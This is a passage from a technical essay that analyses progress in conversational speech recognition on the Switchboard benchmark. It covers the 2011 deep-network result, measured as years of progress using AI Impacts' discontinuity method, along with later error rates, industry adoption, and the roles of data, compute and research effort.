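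Suppose the reference adds $f$ points to every measured rate $E$, so that the real rate is $E - f$. If the measured rate falls from $E_1$ to $E_2$, the real relative reduction is

$$\frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1 - f} = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{E_1}{E_1 - f}$$

The first factor on the right is the measured relative reduction, and the second is the correction. With $f = 1.7$, the correction is 1.08 for a system that starts at 23.6% and 1.5 for one that starts at 5.1%.

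| Change on Hub5'00-SWB | Measured reduction | Reduction without the 1.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures to deep network, 2011: 23.6% to 16.1% | 32% | 34% |
| Microsoft, 2016 to 2017: 5.8% to 5.1% | 12% | 17% |
| Microsoft 2017 to IBM 2021: 5.1% to 4.3% | 16% | 24% |

The measured figures thus understate the late gains by about a third, while the 2011 gain hardly changes.

The correction is only approximate, because a recogniser trained on similar transcripts can learn their conventions and reproduce some of the errors in the reference transcripts, which are then not scored as mistakes. Years of tuning on the same calls probably have the opposite effect and make late gains look too large. The drop from 5.1% to 4.3% also amounts to only about 170 fewer word errors.

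### Newer tests and current models

Researchers still used Hub5'00 in the early 2020s. *Confidence Score Based Speaker Adaptation of Conformer Speech Recognition Systems* (2023) reports error rates of 7.2% on the Switchboard half and 15.0% on CallHome after training on 300 hours. But developers of current models seldom seem to report a Hub5'00 score. In a typical case, Saon, Dekel and colleagues trained IBM's 2025 model partly on Switchboard, Fisher and CallHome, but tested it on audiobooks, meetings, parliamentary speeches and other recordings (*Granite-speech*, 2025). The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech models, uses several of the same test collections (*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, 2026).

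Some researchers still test on Switchboard recordings. Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, tested two models built for voice assistants on a different selection of Switchboard calls and on CallHome. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) is a newer test that uses call-centre conversations in fourteen English accents.

| Test | Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
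| Meetings, headset microphones | IBM Granite-speech | 9.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | IBM Granite-speech | 26.1% |
| Call-centre dialogues | Parakeet V3 | 9.2% |
| Call-centre dialogues | Canary-1B | 11.2% |
| Switchboard calls outside Hub5'00 | Two streaming models | 10.2% and 10.6% |
| CallHome | The same two models | 13.8% and 13.5% |

These rates are higher than the 4.3% of 2021, but they aren't evidence that recognition has become worse, because the record system combined four networks and had settings tuned to its test, while these are single models tested on other recordings. The two streaming models also have to transcribe each word with only 160 milliseconds of later audio. They often make errors at the start of a turn. When the smaller one cleared its memory between turns, as most voice assistants do, it got 51% of first words wrong on the Switchboard calls. Keeping its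 memory of the last substantial turn reduced this to 35%.

Conversation remains much harder to transcribe than read speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best system's error rate at around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Error rates also varied by accent in the call-centre test, where several models had rates more than ten percentage points higher on their worst accent than on their best.

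Switchboard also leaves out some of the difficulty of ordinary conversation, because each caller is recorded on a separate channel. When people talk over each other in a shared recording, recognisers often miss what one of them says. *The timing bottleneck* (2023) found that these omissions could lose up to 15% of all speech, and that no system it tested on informal conversation in six languages came near a 5% error rate.

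### How much of the 2011 design is left

The combination of a deep network and a hidden Markov model was still in use more than a decade later, with newer networks in place of the original. In 2022, *Improving the Training Recipe for a Robust Conformer-based Hybrid Model* used a *conformer*, a network that combines convolution with attention, which lets each moment of the audio draw on information from any other. The same year, *Two-pass Decoding and Cross-adaptation Based System Combination* used a hybrid recogniser alongside an end-to-end one so that each could help correct the other.

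The current models described above no longer use it. In IBM's Granite-speech, a conformer trained with CTC converts the energies in 80 frequency bands into probabilities for 42 characters. A second network condenses the conformer's internal features to ten lists of numbers per second, and a large language model turns these into text. The model has no tied triphone states, pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model. Like the 2011 recogniser, it still starts by computing features every 10 milliseconds and passing them through a deep network.

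The division by prior probabilities also reappeared in the 2021 record work. An end-to-end network learns from its training transcripts which sentences are likely, so adding a separate language model counts that information twice. To avoid this, Tüske and colleagues divided the network's probability for a whole transcript $w$, given the audio $x$, by the probability it would give $w$ without any audio:

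$$p(w \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{network}}(w \mid x)}{p_{\text{network}}(w)}\; p_{\text{language model}}(w)$$

They describe this as the hybrid formula applied to whole sequences instead of single frames. The prior is harder to obtain than in 2011, when counting the states in the training data was enough, so they estimated it with an extra language model trained on the transcripts. With 300 hours of speech, dividing by the prior lowered the error rate by 0.2 to 0.3 points. With 2,000 hours it made no difference, because the network and the separate language model had learned from the same text.

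## One step or several: measuring the shape of the change

Researchers and reporters have described the 2011 result as an abrupt leap, as a continuation of the older hybrid work, and as the start of faster progress. These descriptions overlap, and several of the people involved gave more than one.

### Who described it how

Microsoft's announcement, *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), presented the result as a leap. In it, Seide recalls that the team had hoped for a gain of 16–20%, as in voice search. He tested each new version of the network every few hours and watched the gain pass 30%. He adds that very few individual technologies in speech recognition had ever brought an improvement of that size.

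Rick Rashid, then head of Microsoft's research, made a larger claim after an October 2012 lecture in Tianjin, where software turned his spoken English into Mandarin as he talked. He called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since hidden Markov models arrived in 1979, and gave error rates of 20–25% for the older systems and 14–18% for the network (Language Magazine, 2012). *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun calling jumps of this kind "very rare indeed". Slides from Microsoft Research (2013) made the strongest claim, that Microsoft had cut error from about 23% to under 15% "after no improvement for 10+ years".

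That last statement is wrong, because the best error rate on the EARS programme's fixed set of calls fell by half between 2002 and 2004. Rashid's claim is also doubtful if it covers every task. Context-dependent models, a technique introduced after 1979, cut the errors of SRI's Gaussian recogniser by 65% on Resource Management, though that task was much easier than telephone conversation. Seide's more careful claim fits the evidence better. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to a deep network reduced the error rate 3.3 times as much as discriminative training, the most effective of the four techniques in Microsoft's Gaussian system.

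Nelson Morgan, who had built early hybrid recognisers with Bourlard, put more weight on continuity. In his 2012 article *Deep and Wide*, he discusses the multi-layer systems speech researchers already had and argues for wider layers as well as more of them. Google's Vincent Vanhoucke also stresses the method's age in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (2012). He dates its first working examples to the late 1980s and says a "20-year dry-spell" followed.

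The formula, the tied states and the window of neighbouring frames were old. When Microsoft combined them in a network with a single wide layer, the network made only 5% fewer errors than the Gaussian system on Hub5'00-SWB. The larger gain came with depth, which the hybrids of the 1990s lacked. Depth had worked in voice search a year earlier, and Dong Yu seems to date the breakthrough to that experiment. In *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* (Knies, 2013), he recalls being too excited to sleep after the result and phoning a colleague in China in the middle of the night.

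The same researchers also expected faster progress. Seide told Chang that the results were "just a beginning", and Hinton told Markoff that the approach would improve as long as people kept making it bigger and faster. Hinton and colleagues predicted in 2012 that the gap between neural networks and Gaussian mixtures would keep growing for some time, and a year later Deng and colleagues reported that it was growing.

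### Years of progress in one step

One way to measure abruptness is to ask how long the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, uses this measure for many technologies. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the size of a discontinuity in years is

$$\frac{\text{progress since the last data point}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} \;-\; \text{years since the last data point}$$

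Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress as moderate and one of more than 100 years as large. A robust discontinuity must also depart clearly from a well-established trend. The group examined 38 trends, most of which it chose because they looked abrupt, and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. Its case studies include image recognition and chess but not speech recognition.

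The calculation is easy to do for Switchboard, if the pace before 2011 is known. The natural unit is again the logarithm of the error rate. IBM's short history gives 19.3% for 2000 and 15.2% for 2004, a pace of $\ln(19.3/15.2)/4 = 0.060$ a year, or about 6%. Microsoft's matched comparison on Hub5'00-SWB is then worth

$$\frac{\ln(23.6/16.1)}{0.060} = \frac{0.382}{0.060} \approx 6.4 \text{ years}$$

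Those two IBM history figures come from different calls, so the table also includes two rates of progress measured by testing old and new systems on the same calls. Each cell shows how many years of progress the 2011 network represents on Hub5'00-SWB, before subtracting any elapsed time.

| Gaussian system the network replaces | At 6% a year (2000–2004, different calls) | At 8% a year (Cambridge, 2000–2002) | At 21% a year (best of 2003 to IBM, 2004) |
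|---|---|---|---|
| Matched single pass, 23.6% to 16.1% | 6.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 309 hours, both adapted, 20.4% to 15.5% | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft's best, 17.1% to 16.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Best published, 16.4% to 16.1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

No cell in the table is close to ten years. On RT03S-FSH, the matched comparison gives 6.6 years at the slowest of the three paces. The choice of scale also makes little difference. The matched drop on Hub5'00-SWB equals 7.3 years when measured in percentage points and 5.6 years when measured with the reciprocal of the error rate.

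AI Impacts normally uses the best figure known at each date, so the bottom row applies. The best published Gaussian result dated from 2002, so the formula subtracts the nine years to 2011 and gives a negative answer. At the earlier pace, the word error rate would have reached 16.1% by about the end of 2002.

AI Impacts acknowledges that this way of counting treats a long pause followed by a catch-up as no discontinuity. A researcher in 2010 who thought the field had stalled would have had good reason to be surprised by the drop. Taking the whole period from 2000 to 2011 as the trend, with 16.4% still the record at the end, gives a pace of only 1.5% a year and makes the matched drop equal to 26 years of progress at that pace.

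But the 26-year estimate is unsound because it divides the gap between two ordinary single-pass systems by the pace at which record error rates fell, and new records stopped mainly because the public evaluations did. AI Impacts excludes data points when it expects earlier data to be missing, because an apparent jump would then be uninformative. Switchboard between 2004 and 2011 fits that criterion very well.

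A comparison with earlier single-pass systems would be better, but there are hardly any results to form a series. The first pass of IBM's 2004 recogniser had an error rate of 28.0% on the whole 2003 test, which suggests about 23% on the Fisher half. Microsoft's network had an error rate of 18.5% on that half in 2011, after training on a seventh as much speech. That is a reduction of about a fifth in seven years, or 3% a year. IBM designed its first pass to prepare for later ones, so it may not have been the best single-pass recogniser of its time.

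For comparison, AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, mislabelled 16.4% of the images. Every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25%, so AlexNet cut the error rate by at least a third. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this at three years of progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. AlexNet was therefore not a ten-year discontinuity either, although two years of earlier contests make a very short trend. But it beat every other entry on the same images by a wide margin, a lead the 2011 speech network did not have over the best Gaussian recognisers.

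### Yearly rates

Whether 2011 began a faster trend depends on the error rates in the following years. If an error rate falls from $E_1$ to $E_2$ in $n$ years, the average relative reduction per year is $1-(E_2/E_1)^{1/n}$.

| Period | Error rate | Same calls? | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000, IBM to Cambridge | 43% to 19.3% | No | 15% |
| 1998–2000, Cambridge | 39.5% to 35.0% | Yes | 6% |
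| 2000–2004, Cambridge to IBM | 19.3% to 15.2% | No | 6% |
| 2000–2002, Cambridge | 19.3% to 16.4% | Yes | 8% |
| 2003–2004, best entry to IBM | 20.4% to 16.1% | Yes | 21% |
| 2004–2017, IBM | 16.1% to 8.0% | Yes | 5% |
| 2011–2017, Microsoft | 16.1% to 5.1% | Yes | 17% |
| 2017–2021, Microsoft to IBM | 5.1% to 4.3% | Yes | 4% |

In the rows for longer periods, the error rate falls by 15% a year in the late 1990s, 6% a year in the early 2000s, and 17% a year once networks took over. The first two figures are unreliable because the test set changed. Cambridge's official scores fell by 20% a year between 1998 and 2000, but its recogniser improved by only 6% a year when tested on the same calls. Easier calls could have inflated the 15% for 1995–2000 in the same way. The 6% for 2000–2004 is probably too low, since both same-call comparisons from those years give a higher figure.

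The 17% figure has a different problem because it is measured from Microsoft's network, which was probably worse than the strongest Gaussian systems of 2004, so part of the later improvement was catching up with those systems. Comparing IBM's recognisers with each other avoids this problem, because IBM ran its 2017 system on the old 2003 calls. Their error rate halved in thirteen years, an average fall of 5% a year, which is no faster than in the early 2000s.

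Those thirteen years include the long gap. If the strongest recogniser of 2011 was no better than IBM's from 2004, the error rate halved in six years, falling about 11% a year. If the best 2004 systems had an error rate of 13% on Hub5'00-SWB, which is a rough guess, it fell 14% a year. The best systems after 2011 probably improved at a rate between these two, and any unpublished progress before 2011 would lower it. That is faster than Cambridge's pace in 1998–2002 but slower than in the last year of EARS.

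The fast period ended in 2017, after which the record fell by 4% a year, or 6–7% after subtracting the estimated 1.7 points of error in the reference transcript. No lower score seems to have appeared since 2021. By then there was little left to gain on this test, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily apply to speech recognition in general.

### The 2011 share of the total

The error rate on Hub5'00-SWB fell from 23.6% for the matched Gaussian baseline of 2011 to 5.1% for Microsoft's 2017 system. The table shows each year's share of that fall, measured in logarithms.

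| Year | Error rate | Relative reduction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 23.6% to 16.1% | 32% | 25% |
| 2013 | 16.1% to 12.6% | 22% | 16% |
| 2014 | 12.6% to 10.4% | 17% | 13% |
| 2015 | 10.4% to 8.0% | 23% | 17% |
| 2016 | 8.0% to 5.8% | 28% | 21% |
| 2017 | 5.8% to 5.1% | 12% | 8% |

In relative terms, the 2011 reduction is the largest, but not by much. The later years in the table cut the error rate by an average of about a fifth each. In percentage points, 2011 accounts for 41% of the total fall, which is one reason it stands out so much on an ordinary graph.

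The 2011 share depends even more on the starting point. It falls from 25% to less than 2% if we start from the best published Gaussian result, 16.4%. If the best Gaussian systems of 2004 would have scored about 13%, the 2011 network did not lower the record error rate.

Laboratories also got the later reductions by changing several things at once, often including the training data and the language model, while Microsoft got the 32% by replacing the acoustic model alone. A quarter of the total reduction is a large share for one component, even if that component combined depth, wider input and realigned labels.

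### How quickly companies switched

Networks had competed with Gaussian mixtures for two decades without displacing them. After August 2011, companies switched within a year or two.

Microsoft put a deep network into its Audio Video Indexing Service, MAVIS, in June 2012, less than ten months after the paper. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, calls this the first such release in a commercial product. In Microsoft's tests, the network made 10–20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian methods. It also took about 30% less processing time because it did not need several passes to adapt to each speaker.

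The 2011 papers had no result for a network trained on much more than 309 hours, a gap the MAVIS figures partly fill. By 2012 the team had scaled its method to thousands of hours. A reduction of 10–20% equals two to four years of progress at the 2000–2004 pace. That range is probably a fairer estimate of what networks added to a strong commercial recogniser than either the 33% of the matched comparison or the near-zero gain over Microsoft's 2,000-hour system. But Knies doesn't name a test set, and the figure comes from the company selling the service.

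Google followed with Jelly Bean, a version of its Android phone software. Vanhoucke announced in August 2012 that the neural network behind its speech recognition cut errors by over 20%. Users had the network before researchers presented the underlying paper, *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), at a conference that September. In November Markoff listed Apple's Siri, which used Nuance's speech recognition, among the services already using deep learning. By then IBM's research group had built deep networks for broadcast news and Switchboard.

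Microsoft's voice search, the subject of the 2010 experiment, switched to deep networks only in June 2013. Knies reports that its word error rate improved by 15% and its speed doubled. Yu said at the time that most industrial recognisers used deep networks. Google Voice transcription, however, used Gaussian mixtures from its launch in 2009 until Google replaced them with LSTM networks in 2015, according to Beaufays's *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (2015).

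Fast adoption is some evidence for a leap, since companies had little reason to replace working systems for a small gain. Adoption was also fast for a practical reason. Deng and colleagues point out that using tied states as the network's outputs left the decoding algorithm largely unchanged, so a company could replace the acoustic model and keep most of its existing software.

### Computing power, data and effort

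The same team trained both systems on the same speech, so the matched comparison shows that the method produced the 2011 gain. There is no such comparison for the faster pace afterwards. Deng and colleagues credit computing power, training data and better software engineering along with improved learning procedures, and Vanhoucke gives a similar list.

Data is the easiest of these to separate. In 2021 Tüske and colleagues reached 5.0% on Hub5'00-SWB with the same 300 hours of speech Microsoft had used ten years earlier, and 4.3% with 2,000 hours. On a log scale, the 300-hour system achieved 89% of the fall from 16.1% to 4.3%, so more transcribed speech accounts for about a tenth of the progress on this test. The share would be larger on RT03S-FSH, where the added calls resemble the test calls more closely.

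Computing power was necessary, because training the 2011 network without a GPU would have taken years. But it was not enough by itself, because enlarging a single-layer network or a Gaussian system soon stopped helping.

Faster machines probably mattered more by letting laboratories run more experiments. In 2011 one training run took weeks. Google soon divided the work among many computers, as Deng and colleagues describe. Copies of the network process different parts of the data at the same time and send their corrections to a central server, which updates the shared weights. Each copy works with slightly outdated weights, but training still works despite the resulting errors. In 2017 Microsoft Research said that its own software toolkit and cloud GPUs had helped it train models and test new ideas faster.

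Methods and computing are hard to separate here because some of the new methods reduced the computation needed for training. One was the *rectified linear unit*, which replaces the S-shaped curve with the rule $y = \max(x, 0)$. Networks with these units learn much faster, so a laboratory can try more designs on the same machines.

Training an old design with newer resources is a partial test. In Microsoft's 2016 experiments, an ordinary deep network reached 10.2% on Hub5'00-SWB with 2,000 hours of speech, speaker vectors and sequence training, while the best convolutional network reached 8.5%. The 2011 figure was 16.1%, so 5.9 of the 7.6 points of improvement came without changing the basic type of network. A full test would also train the 2016 designs within the computing budget of 2011.

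Effort is the hardest factor to rule out. Gaussian systems improved by 21% or 22% in the last year of EARS, when several funded laboratories were working towards the same target. Chen and colleagues judged that new data and new algorithms had contributed about equally to IBM's progress. If so, algorithms alone improved the Gaussian systems by roughly 11% a year, and the networks trained on a fixed 300 hours also improved by 11% a year from 2011 to 2021.

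The match is partly luck, since one figure comes from a single year and a rough judgement, and the other covers a decade. Still, it means the faster pace after 2011 is not in itself evidence that networks were easier to improve than Gaussian mixtures, because many more people may have been working on the problem again. The difference in duration does favour the networks. With them, error rates kept falling at that pace for much longer than EARS lasted, even at levels where each further gain should have been harder.

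A better test would have required a strong laboratory to keep developing Gaussian systems after 2011 with as many people, as much speech data and the same computers as its rivals. The laboratories best able to do that had switched to neural networks by 2012. Yearly figures for the number of researchers and the computing time devoted to Switchboard would also help by allowing a comparison of progress per unit of effort before and after the switch.
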